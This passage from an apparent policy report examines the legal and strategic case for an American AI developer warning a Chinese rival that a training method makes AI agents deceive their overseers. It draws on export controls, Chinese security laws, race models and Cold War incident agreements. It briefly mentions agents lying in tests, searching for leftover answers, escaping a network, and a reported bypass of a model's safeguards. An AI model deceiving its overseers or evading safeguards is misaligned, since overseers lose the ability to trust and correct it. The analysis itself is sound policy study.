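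Most code for testing whether an agent lies would not be a hacking tool, but the recipient might still refuse to run it. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a rival could hide a backdoor in jointly developed infrastructure, and code from an American competitor carries a similar risk. A written description of the test would take longer to use, but the Chinese engineers could build their own version and the American lawyers would have less to check.

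### What remains of the controls on weights?

In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most capable closed models on the control list. The Trump administration stopped enforcing that rule four months later. A new rule formally removed the entry on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Sending weights to a Chinese company is still legally risky. Weights that a developer keeps private don't count as published, and handing them over is probably a release of technology, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's website. Licence requirements for listed companies and military-intelligence users also remain, and Commerce can impose new ones on a single developer by private letter. Just Security reports that Commerce has done this fairly regularly for chips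 and chipmaking equipment bound for China.

The Chinese developer rarely needs the original weights to learn about the fault. If the same method also makes a small model deceptive, the American company could publish the small model, and the exemption for published material would probably apply. Foreign engineers could then observe the deception without seeing the American company's best model.

The November rule also restricts remote access to chips. A supplier needs a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will give companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also covers computing power used to train or supply models for such companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements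 On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

None of the five messages provides computing power, so the rule adds little to the restrictions on warnings. It could matter if the American developer helped the Chinese team repeat a large training run in a foreign data centre. A few engineers testing a finished model would normally need far fewer chips than the threshold.

The rule does add to the uncertainty about online services. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale calls the new rule a significant exception to that guidance in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Since Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also negotiates the incident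 channel, his department may be well placed to seek an exemption for warnings.

### The suspension of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not block foreign nationals alone at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

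The order followed a warning from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who told officials that an Amazon researcher had found a way around Fable's safeguards (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Officials feared that attackers could use the technique to get help with hacking. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration had found only a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find.

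On 26 June, Commerce allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Its legal argument for the controls remains doubtful. The order relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but it applied to every foreign national. It also treated access to a model as an export of the model, although a user who queries a model never sees its weights or source code. Mayer Brown notes that three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treated remote access to cloud software differently. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada challenged the order in court.

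The Commerce Department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Harvard Law Review argues that this reply is unconvincing, because the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs even though engineers can, with a lot of work, reconstruct source code from them.

The order restricted access to two named models, but its text did not forbid anyone to describe their faults. It would affect warnings indirectly. If a similar order covered the deceptive model in the example, the developer could not let Chinese engineers question it online, and its own foreign staff would have to stop studying it. The developer would also know that one company's report about a weakness had taken a competitor's products off the market for more than two weeks, and it might reasonably fear that a detailed letter to Beijing would reach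 Washington and lead to an order against its own model.

### When could Washington classify the finding?

The president's order on classification covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that others produce for it. Officials therefore can't normally classify a company's discovery about its own training method, even an alarming one, though they can ask the company not to disclose it.

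Different rules apply if the developer found the deception while working on a military contract, or if a government laboratory helped test the model with secret material. Nuclear weapons design is a special case because American law can restrict information about it even when a private person produces that information. If the agents had deceived their overseers during a test of nuclear knowledge, the developer could probably still describe the deception in general terms, but would need government clearance before sharing the questions and answers.

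### Can the Chinese developer write back?

Suppose the Chinese company tries the method, sees the same deception, and wants to send its results to the American developer. Several Chinese laws could apply, and most give officials considerable discretion.

- The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, protects matters that the authorities have designated as secret, including some in science and technology. An ordinary company's test results would not normally qualify, but results from a state research project might. The revised law also requires protection for "work secrets", which are less sensitive matters that arise in official work.
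- The Data Security Law of 2021 restricts exports of "important data", which could endanger national security, the economy or public safety if it leaked. Under rules from 2024, a company need not seek a security review for data that the authorities have not identified as important. A summary of test results could probably go abroad, but complete logs from an agent that worked in a power grid might not.
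- The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, covers illegally providing foreigners with documents or data "related to national security and interests", even if they aren't state secrets. The law does not define the phrase precisely.

The Data Security Law also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without approval. The Chinese developer could therefore send an American competitor some results that it couldn't send to the FBI. If the deception depended on a flaw in the developer's own software, China's vulnerability rules would also apply.

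A Chinese engineer has reason to read the espionage law cautiously. In 2023 the authorities raided Capvision, a consultancy that arranged paid conversations between Chinese specialists and clients, and state media accused it of helping foreigners obtain secrets. An unpaid exchange about AI safety is very different from selling expert advice, but both involve a specialist giving foreigners non-public technical details.

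Six government decrees that China has issued since April 2026 may make such exchanges harder. The State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the US Trade Representative warned American companies about them on 30 November. The main provisions that could affect warnings, according to China Money Network's *China Decrees Put American Companies at Greater Risk, U.S. Warns* (2026), are these:

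| Decree | What it does, in the American account | Possible effect on a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 834 | Allows penalties for harming supply-chain security, possibly including by audits | An American customer may hesitate to investigate a Chinese supplier's faulty agent |
| 835 | Penalises compliance with foreign rules that China considers unjustified | A Chinese developer may be unable to answer a foreign regulator |
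| 837 | Limits transfers of technology, data and technical staff abroad | Test code and detailed results may need approval |
| 841 | Permits exit bans on Chinese citizens who break export-control rules | An engineer who sends too much may lose the right to travel |

The other two decrees concern critical minerals and semiconductor designs and have little to do with AI incidents.

China used Decree 835 in May and August to stop people from assisting two EU subsidy inquiries involving the security company Nuctech and the online retailer JD.com. Beijing could conceivably do the same if the EU's AI Office asked a Chinese developer about an incident. It has not publicly done so, and it might see less reason to obstruct a safety question than a subsidy case.

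A former Trump administration official told Reuters that the U.S. government advisory was meant to give Washington leverage over China, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax. The official also found it unusual that neither the Treasury nor the Commerce Department had joined in issuing it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Warn China Decrees Raise Legal Risks for American Firms* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry rejected the American assessment the next day.

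### Why lawyers may stop a lawful warning

Wilfully breaking American export law can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and the government can impose civil penalties even for honest mistakes. No American law appears to punish a developer for failing to warn a Chinese competitor. A lawyer who is unsure whether the developer may send the test code will therefore probably advise leaving it out, even if sending it is legal.

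The developer can ask BIS for advice, but its rules allow 30 days for an advisory opinion, and a licence application can take 90 days. Waiting might be acceptable for a training method the Chinese company plans to use next year, but it would be useless if the deceptive agent had already escaped.

A company can also lose trade secret protection for a method if it doesn't take reasonable steps to keep it secret, and describing the method to a competitor without a confidentiality agreement would probably fail that test. The company could ask the recipient to sign one, though enforcing it in China might be difficult. Individual engineers should not send the details on their own, because giving away an employer's trade secret to benefit a foreign government is a serious crime in the United States.

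The warning letter would also be evidence of when the American developer knew about the danger, which would matter if it kept using the method and its agents later harmed somebody. But the internal test records would still exist if the developer said nothing to the Chinese company, and fixing the fault promptly would be a better defence than hiding it.

Competition law is probably a smaller obstacle than companies fear. It mainly concerns agreements that reduce competition, such as a promise by two companies to delay their next models. A one-way warning about deceptive agents involves no such promise. American competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to break the law, but their statement did not address AI training methods or Chinese rivals.

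Contracts may restrict sharing even when public law allows it. If the developer found the deception in a bank's private data, or learned about part of it from an outside testing company, it would have to remove those details or ask permission to share them. If the finding came from another American developer through the Frontier Model Forum, the forum's agreement might also prevent the developer from passing it to a Chinese company.

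### What would a safe harbour protect?

A safe harbour is a legal promise that people who meet certain conditions won't face penalties or lawsuits. The nearest American model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protected companies from many lawsuits and competition claims when they shared signs of cyberattacks for defensive purposes. Companies had to remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

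The act fits the example badly. It covered threats to computer systems, so a training method that makes agents lie would qualify only if the deception also threatened a network's security. Its definition of a private company excluded foreign powers, which can include businesses that a foreign government directs and controls. Congress let the act lapse in October 2025 and then revived it for short periods, so a company planning to exchange warnings over a long period would want more permanent protection.

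In 2024, Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed a different safe harbour, in which AI developers would promise not to sue independent researchers or close their accounts for testing models in good faith. This could help outsiders find and publish faults in both American and Chinese systems. Criminals might pretend to be researchers, though, so developers would still need a way to tell them apart. The proposal also protects people who find faults in someone else's model, but the company in the example wants to report a fault in its own.

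Extending the existing provision on disclosing software vulnerabilities would help that company more. Commerce could state that a developer may send a foreign company a description of dangerous model behaviour, the test results and the remedy, if the purpose is to prevent harm. The extension could exclude model weights and require separate permission for code. The existing provision is a good precedent because governments wrote it after researchers showed that a control on hacking tools was obstructing repairs.

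Safety information can also improve a model. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers and made them both safer and more useful. A full account of how to stop agents from lying might help a Chinese company build agents that customers trust with more work. A developer could also label ordinary technical help as a warning. Limiting the exemption to what the recipient needs to detect and stop the fault would reduce both risks, but officials and companies would disagree about where that limit lies.

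Protection from lawsuits has another drawback, because people harmed by an AI system may need the developer's warning as evidence. Congress could shield developers from liability for sending a warning, but not from claims over the harm. Developers would then have one less reason to stay silent and would still have a financial incentive to build safer systems.

Some companies would probably want to notify the US government before writing to a competitor in China. This would reassure their lawyers but might make the message less welcome, since the recipient could suspect that American intelligence had edited it. An American safe harbour also could not protect a Chinese engineer who replied with her own results. For that, the Chinese government would have to tell its companies which safety information they may send abroad without being accused of leaking technology or secrets.

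## When does it pay a state to warn its rival?

Even where the law allows a warning, a government has to decide whether sending it is worthwhile. Take again the American developer whose new training method makes its agents deceive their overseers, and suppose officials in Washington learn that a Chinese company is about to adopt it. Whether a warning would pay depends on five quantities:

- q, the chance that the Chinese company suffers the same failure if nobody warns it;
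- r, the chance that it suffers the failure if it heeds a warning;
- b, the chance that it believes the warning;
- H, the harm from the failure that would reach the United States;
- D, the disclosure cost, meaning what the warning gives away about American capabilities, methods, sources or weaknesses.

A heeded warning lowers the chance of failure by q − r. Since the company may not believe it, the harm it prevents is on average b(q − r)H. Sending the warning pays when

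b(q − r)H > D.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that q = 0.10, r = 0.04, H = 100 and D = 4. If the Chinese company is certain to believe the warning (b = 1), the gain is 0.06 × 100 = 6, which is more than D. If the company is only 50% likely to believe it (b = 0.5), the gain falls to 3, and the state is better off not warning. The state breaks even when the chance of belief is two-thirds.

H covers only harm to the sender. If the deceptive agents will only run hospital schedules in Chengdu, H is close to zero, and under the rule the sender should stay silent even though patients may suffer. A government that cares about those patients can add their losses to H. A company deciding alone will probably also leave out most of the harm to other Americans, so it may stay silent when its government would want it to warn the rival.

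The value of q depends on what the rival already knows. DeepSeek's engineers discovered for themselves that agents search for leftover answers, so an American warning about that would have changed little and given away almost nothing new.

A warning can backfire if its remedy encourages the rival to take more risks. Suppose the Chinese company plans to run 100 agents, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious failure. The chance of at least one failure is about 0.10. If an American remedy halves the danger from each agent and the company therefore runs 300, the chance rises to about 0.14, which makes r larger than q.

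### Counting the warnings that come back

A warning may also bring others in return. Let p be the chance that sending it leads the rival to send a warning it would otherwise have withheld, and V the value of that warning to the original sender. The rule becomes

b(q − r)H + pV > D.

In the example with b = 0.5, sending the warning left the United States worse off by 1. If a Chinese warning would save the United States harm worth 5, a greater than one-in-five chance of getting one in return would make the American warning worth sending.

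A state cannot easily tell whether its rival is keeping its side of a bargain to exchange warnings. If Beijing sends nothing for a year, Chinese developers may have had no serious failures, may have hidden them from their government, or may have reported them to officials who withheld them. A strict rule of one warning for each one received would also encourage both sides to send trivial cases to keep the numbers even.

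Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants a relationship with China built on "balance and reciprocity", The Straits Times reported. Reciprocity need not mean exchanging the same thing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries. The bargain can hold without a court or an inspector if each side gains more from continuing it than from breaking it. For AI incidents, the United States might send technical warnings, and China might in return quickly help to trace agents on Chinese servers. China's help would be easier to check than a promise to report every failure, because American officials would know whether they had received the help they asked for.

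### What could a warning give away?

In April 2025, Bucknall and colleagues listed four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. They rated these risks for several kinds of cooperation, including shared protocols (agreed written procedures) and evaluations (tests of what models can do and how safe they are). The table adds an example of how an incident warning could create each risk.

| Risk | Example in an incident warning | Rating for protocols | Rating for evaluations |
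|---|---|---|---|
| Advances AI capabilities generally | The remedy makes agents reliable enough for many more jobs | Minimal | Minimal to moderate |
| Advances the rival's capabilities in particular | The report includes the instructions that drew out a model's hidden skill | Minimal | Minimal to moderate |
| Exposes other sensitive information | An account of an agent inside a power grid describes the grid's defences | Minimal | Moderate |
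| Gives openings for harm | The receiver attacks a weakness before the sender has repaired it | Minimal | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols rate lower because writing one mostly means recording what both sides already know. Neither side needs access to the other's models, and the drafters can leave out sensitive subjects. Bucknall and colleagues count incident standards as protocols. Rivals could agree on what an "AI incident" is, how serious it must be to require a report, and which details should go to whom.

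Evaluations are riskier because good testers need techniques that bring out a model's best performance, and those techniques can also improve the model in ordinary use. Bucknall and colleagues cite the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved a language model's answers on many tasks. Joint tests may also require one side to give the other privileged access to its systems.

The ratings are expert judgements, not measurements, and the risk of an actual incident report would depend on its subject. A report about criminals misusing a chatbot may need little detail about the model, but one about a dangerous test result may be useless without the technique that produced it, which makes it much more like an evaluation.

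By this reasoning, the exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects is riskier than an agreement on what counts as an incident. It could still be fairly safe if officials compare ways of supervising AI agents. Bucknall and colleagues thought cooperating on tests of supervision systems would avoid some of the risks of cooperating on tests of the models themselves.

### Two models of a dangerous race

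Warnings often reveal how advanced the sender is, and formal models suggest that this knowledge can be dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

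A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams settle on a Nash equilibrium, a set of safety levels at which no team would gain by changing only its own.

The table applies the formulas to two teams. A larger μ means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less.

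| Whose capability the teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Disaster risk: μ = 1.5, e = 1 | μ = 1.5, e = 0.5 | μ = 4, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | μ / 2e | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | Own capability / (1 + e) | 50% | 33% | 8% |
| Both teams' | Lead over the rival / e | 52% | 30% | 23% |

Armstrong and colleagues use "the curse of too much information" to describe how teams in a race can take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. In a race where skill matters most (μ = 4), a team that knows only its own capability cuts corners only if it is weak, and weak teams rarely win. If both capabilities are public, two strong teams will also cut corners when they see that they are closely matched.

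A government can't forget what its own laboratories can do, so in practice it chooses between keeping that knowledge private and making it public. With μ = 1.5, this choice makes little difference, though making the knowledge public is slightly safer when enmity is lower. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement would need.

In an earlier model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A state that leads by L after subtracting its precautions wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−mL)), where m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 60% chance of winning if m = 2 and a 98% chance if m = 20.

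Emery-Xu and colleagues found that states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut corners on safety when they learn they are close. Their main simulation, with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, varied m, which determines how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. At m = 6, for example, a lead of 0.2 gives a 77% chance. Public knowledge was safer than private knowledge when m was below about 6, and more dangerous above it. Nobody has measured m for AI, so governments can't use the model to tell whether they are above or below that threshold.

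The historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues give illustrate their model but don't test it. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping to persuade the United States that racing was pointless. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead, and the Americans built faster. By 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a credible account of Soviet capabilities might have prevented the race. But a truthful account would have shown how far behind the Soviets were, so Moscow had no wish to give one.

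### Is knowledge of a danger different?

Neither race model includes a decision to warn. Emery-Xu and colleagues fix in advance what each state knows and leave voluntary disclosure to later research. In both models, everyone also knows exactly how dangerous it is to cut corners, so a warning about deceptive agents would have no misjudgment to correct.

In Armstrong and colleagues' simplest case, teams know nobody's capability, including their own. With μ = 1.5 and e = 1, two teams that understand the danger choose a safety level of 0.75, and the disaster risk is 25%. If we change the case so that both teams believe cutting corners is only 80% as dangerous as it really is, they choose a safety level of 0.5, and the true risk doubles to 50%. A warning that corrected both teams' beliefs would halve the risk without revealing either team's capability to the other.

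*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a different model. Two firms advance their technology while safety research improves at a fixed speed, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. The danger grows as the technology moves further beyond what safety research can handle. When the danger is low, both firms race. A higher danger makes it easier to sustain an equilibrium in which the leading firm stops and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. Faster safety progress has the same effect, which suggests that sharing remedies could also help.

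But these firms already know how great the danger is, so the result applies to a warning only if the rival believes it. Accurate information could also show that a method is safer than the rival feared, and the rival might then reasonably take fewer precautions.

The finding that knowledge can make a race more dangerous therefore applies to what a warning reveals about capabilities, but not to hazards in general. For example, "Our agents lied in 60 of 1,000 tests" is mostly about a hazard, while "Our agents found an unknown flaw and broke out of a secure network" also reveals how good American agents are at hacking. If the two countries are close in the race and a small lead is decisive, that could push the rival to cut corners on safety.

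Sharing a remedy can have a similar effect. *Safety Not Guaranteed* also models technology races. In its model, a state that is behind and is moderately hostile or less capable does not use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader. Help that closes the gap could therefore lead that state to use the technology sooner.

### Why a rival may suspect a trick

A rival that receives a warning has good reason to ask how the sender would benefit from being believed. If the US government tells a Chinese company that its next training method is dangerous, the company may lose six months checking the claim while American competitors move ahead.

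China's reaction to a broader appeal shows how strong this suspicion can be. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the AI industry to slow down. He also asked Washington not to sell powerful chips to China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres. Beijing called the plan a Cold War script (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). To a Chinese official, the warning and the request to hold China back were parts of the same plan.

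A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still keep going while its rivals do, as the teams in the race models do. This weakens the argument in Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* that a company that truly believed the industry should slow down would act accordingly. The article pointed out that Anthropic was still buying vast amounts of computing power and that Amodei's essay came out the day after the company's plans for a huge share sale became public. A Chinese reader still can't tell whether a company that keeps going is sincere.

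A Huxiu commentary, *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026), compared the appeal to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in Chinese history at which the host's side planned to kill the guest. It warned that model tests, monitoring of computing power and outside verification could turn American industry standards into international rules that would stop China from catching up. Shared protocols are rated low risk, and writing them may reveal few secrets, but a government can still fear that the other side will write them to its own advantage. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that states have used standard-setting in this way.

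Chinese state media attacked Amodei's motives, but an official Chinese standards body made a technical judgement close to his. On 14 September it published an updated safety framework warning that AI was showing a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", meaning that AI helps to build better AI. Amodei had cited the same danger, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. A warning from a Chinese scientist, or one that Chinese engineers could check themselves, might have met much less resistance.

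Sending a warning through a private laboratory instead of a government may not help much. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. A private letter from an American laboratory could look to them like a message from Washington.

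### What makes a warning believable?

A warning is easiest to believe when the receiver can test it. If the American developer describes its training method and its test for deception, the Chinese company can train a small model the same way and count how often it lies, without having to trust the sender. It couldn't run a similar experiment to check a claim that AI in general is moving too fast.

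A sender can also make its warning more credible by accepting a loss that a liar would avoid. Patell and Guest describe such costly signals when discussing the harder problem of how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. If the American developer has already publicly withdrawn its own agents because of the fault, the warning is unlikely to be a trick, because the developer has slowed itself down first. Sending the same warning to American companies on the same day would have a similar effect. Adding a demand for tighter chip controls would make the warning less credible.

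Public promises can help too. Washington could promise never to use information from a Chinese warning to choose targets for sanctions or cyberattacks. Patell and Guest call this "tying hands", because breaking the promise would damage the country's reputation. They doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and point out that a country's intentions can change with its officials. Both problems would affect warnings. But if governments exchanged warnings many times, starting with minor cases, the risk of losing future warnings would give each side some reason to keep its word.

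The details that make a warning believable also tend to raise its disclosure cost. In the earlier example, a warning that the rival is sure to believe brings a gain of 6 before that cost is subtracted. A general note might have an even chance of being believed and a disclosure cost of 1, for a net gain of 2. Adding test results might raise the chance to 90% and the cost to 4, for a net gain of 1.4. Adding the test code and full logs might make belief certain but raise the cost to 7, for a net loss of 1. The general note is therefore the best choice here, although the rival may well ignore it. If the note left out what the Chinese engineers need to fix the fault, r would be higher and the note's advantage could disappear.

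### Should the default be silence?

A government can make a serious case for saying nothing. The harm from disclosure is immediate and the information can't be taken back, while the benefit depends on a failure that may never happen and a rival that may not listen. If there were only a 20% chance that the rival would believe the warning, H would have to exceed 333 in the original example to justify a warning with a D of 4. The warning might also reach Chinese security services, help a competitor build better agents, or reveal how close the two countries are. A government that believes its lead makes the world safer will count any loss of that lead as part of D. It may also expect the rival to learn of the danger from published research anyway.

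The case for silence is strongest against a detailed report, but the sender can choose a less revealing message. In the example, a warning with a disclosure cost of 1 needs only a little more than a one-in-six chance of being believed to be worth sending. To justify silence, officials would have to show that even the least revealing useful message would do their state more harm than good. That is hard to show for a warning such as "this training method makes agents lie; check their actions against their reports".

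Winning the AI race would not protect a state from its rival's accidents either. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race becomes more dangerous as the eventual loser's precautions matter more to overall safety. Those precautions matter a great deal in AI because developers in both the United States and China release models long before either country has won. The United States could have the best laboratories in the world and still suffer from a failure in China that it knew how to prevent. Chinese officials might even mistake the failure for an American attack.

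Silence can also make later warnings less effective. If Beijing discovers that Washington knew about the deceptive agents for a year, it has less reason to believe Washington's next warning or to send one of its own. This loss, like the harm from the failure itself, counts in favor of warning.

A state may still be right to delay a warning if any useful message would expose a weakness it hasn't fixed. As with software flaws, a state that fixes the weakness first reveals much less when it sends the warning. But it should wait only if the rival's AI agents are unlikely to fail in the same way in the meantime.

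## How have rivals shared accident information in other fields?

Rival governments have promised to tell each other about nuclear accidents, collisions at sea, disease outbreaks and possible satellite collisions. The United States also told the Soviet Union how to make nuclear weapons harder to set off without permission. Most of these arrangements worked best when the other side would probably have noticed the danger anyway, and several failed when only one side could see it.

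| Arrangement | What triggers a notice | What it contains | How fast | How the receiver can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US sharing of nuclear locks, 1960s or later | Nothing; the United States chose to share | Ideas or basic designs | No deadline | By building and testing a lock |
| US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, 1971 | A possible unexplained nuclear detonation, or unidentified objects on missile-warning systems, if it could create a risk of nuclear war | Not specified | Immediately | No agreed method |
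| US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, 1972 | A collision, damage or another incident between the two sides' ships or aircraft | "Appropriate information" | No deadline | Its own crews' records, and a yearly review |
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, 1986 | A radioactive release that may cross a border and affect another country's safety | Time, place, likely cause, size of the release, weather | "Forthwith" | Its own radiation monitors |
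| World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), 1989 | A safety event at a member's plant | What happened, why, and the lessons | No deadline in law | Visits by engineers from other operators |
| International Health Regulations, 2005 | Four listed diseases always; other events that meet two of four criteria | Cases, deaths, laboratory results, countermeasures | 24 hours after the country assesses the event | The World Health Organization (WHO) can follow up unofficial reports |
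| US–China satellite notices | A predicted close approach | Which satellite should move | Before the approach | Its own tracking |

### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that disables a nuclear weapon until someone enters the right code. In June 1962 John F. Kennedy decided to buy them for all the US nuclear weapons that had been or would be sent to NATO commands, according to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). He also had reason to want locks on Soviet weapons, because a rogue Soviet officer could have started a nuclear war.

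Accounts differ on what the United States shared and when. Bucknall and colleagues report that it shared basic lock designs in the early 1960s, and that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. In another account, American officials described the idea in public and expected Moscow to take note. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, discussed the locks in a speech in December 1962. In a third account, the United States offered the technology in 1971. The Soviet Union developed its own locks, but the public evidence doesn't show how much American help contributed.

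The sharing did not extend to China. When Chinese officials asked for help with such locks in the early 1990s, the Clinton administration reportedly refused because it feared revealing too much about American weapon design. By then engineers had built the locks much more deeply into the warheads, so explaining them would have revealed more than it did in 1962, although an unauthorised launch was still just as dangerous.

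Something similar could happen with AI. A developer can tell a rival to block an agent's outgoing traffic while revealing little about its own models. If future safeguards depend on how a company trains its best models, explaining those safeguards will reveal far more.

### Two false alarms that nobody reported

The 1971 agreement is unusual because it covers near misses. Each side must immediately notify the other when its missile-warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, if either event could create a risk of nuclear war.

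In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live computers of the North American air defence command, and the computers showed a large Soviet missile attack. Officers checked their radars and satellites and found no missiles. Washington did not tell Moscow about the false alarm. After the press reported it, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Jimmy Carter to complain.

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. The Soviet government did not tell the Americans, and the story became widely known only in the 1990s.

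A lawyer could argue that the agreement's wording covered neither case, because there were no real objects to detect. But the agreement was meant to keep events like these from starting a war. To report them, each government would have had to admit that its own warning system could signal an attack when there was none.

In October 1986, an explosion in a missile tube crippled the Soviet nuclear submarine K-219 near Bermuda, and Moscow informed Washington within about a day. The submarine had surfaced in waters that American forces watched closely, so the accident would not have stayed secret for long. Moscow's silence over the Chernobyl disaster that April had also done it serious political damage.

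The agreement also requires advance warning of some missile tests, which has produced many routine notices. Since 1988 the two countries have sent these through their nuclear risk reduction centres. The notices reveal little that the other side couldn't see by satellite, and they give staff regular practice in using the line.

### Collisions at sea

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships bumped each other, and their aircraft made mock attacks. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement banned the most dangerous of these practices and required the two navies to exchange information about incidents. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) quotes the clause that sent these reports through each navy's attaché in the other's capital. The attachés were naval officers, so they had the expertise to understand a report about a near collision.

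The U.S. Navy's instructions, *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), show how the exchange was supposed to work. A crew promptly sends a message with positions, courses, speeds and any signals exchanged, so that the navy can raise the matter with the Russian attaché. A detailed report follows within 15 working days. It should include a chronology, a reconstruction on a chart and, if possible, video, which the instructions call by far the most convincing evidence. They also tell officers not to describe these exchanges as diplomatic protests, which the U.S. government makes through diplomats.

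Both navies bring their cases to a yearly review, which continued even when relations were very bad. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans accused Soviet ships and aircraft of eight violations around the USS *Harlan County* in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that the US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow on 12 May. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the review was the place to seek redress for violations, and that the Soviets might treat a postponement as a breach. The Americans attended but declined the lavish social programme, and their hosts repeatedly pointed out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

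Navy Secretary John Lehman said the reviews changed behaviour on both sides. In 1983 he said that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped". The Americans in turn changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers. The Federation of American Scientists records that in 1985 he said incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Lehman was judging his own service's agreement, and other changes may have contributed to the decline. But his account is more believable because it includes an American concession.

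The agreement worked without defining precisely how close was too close. Raynova notes that it set up a committee to consider fixed minimum distances, but an article from the U.S. Naval Institute was still proposing them after 2017. Officers could instead argue about individual encounters every year. Governments setting up an AI channel could do the same with borderline incidents, provided they actually meet.

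The agreement failed in several ways:

- It covers submarines only on the surface. It therefore offered little protection in 1984, when the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk* collided with a submarine believed to be Soviet, as reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *US carrier and submarine collide in Sea of Japan*. Navies want to keep their submarines hidden, so rules for submerged ones would have had a much higher disclosure cost.
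- It does not apply inside territorial waters. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped the USS *Yorktown* and the USS *Caron* off Crimea. Aceves quotes the *Caron*'s message, which called this a violation of the agreement. Moscow said that the Americans had entered Soviet waters, and its public statement did not mention a collision, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988).
- Crews don't report everything. The U.S. Navy's *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (2022) admitted that underreporting of incidents with Russia was weakening the American position at the yearly reviews. This happened in a disciplined service with written instructions and a 15-day deadline.

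Copp (2016) reported that the yearly meeting went ahead even after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, when the two navies were no longer in regular contact. The most recent publicly announced meeting appears to have been in May 2021, described in the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). A separate high-level military channel lapsed that autumn, and the two countries agreed to restore it only in February 2026, according to gCaptain's *US and Russia Reestablish Military Hotline After 3 Years of Silence* (2026).

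### Radiation and reactor operators

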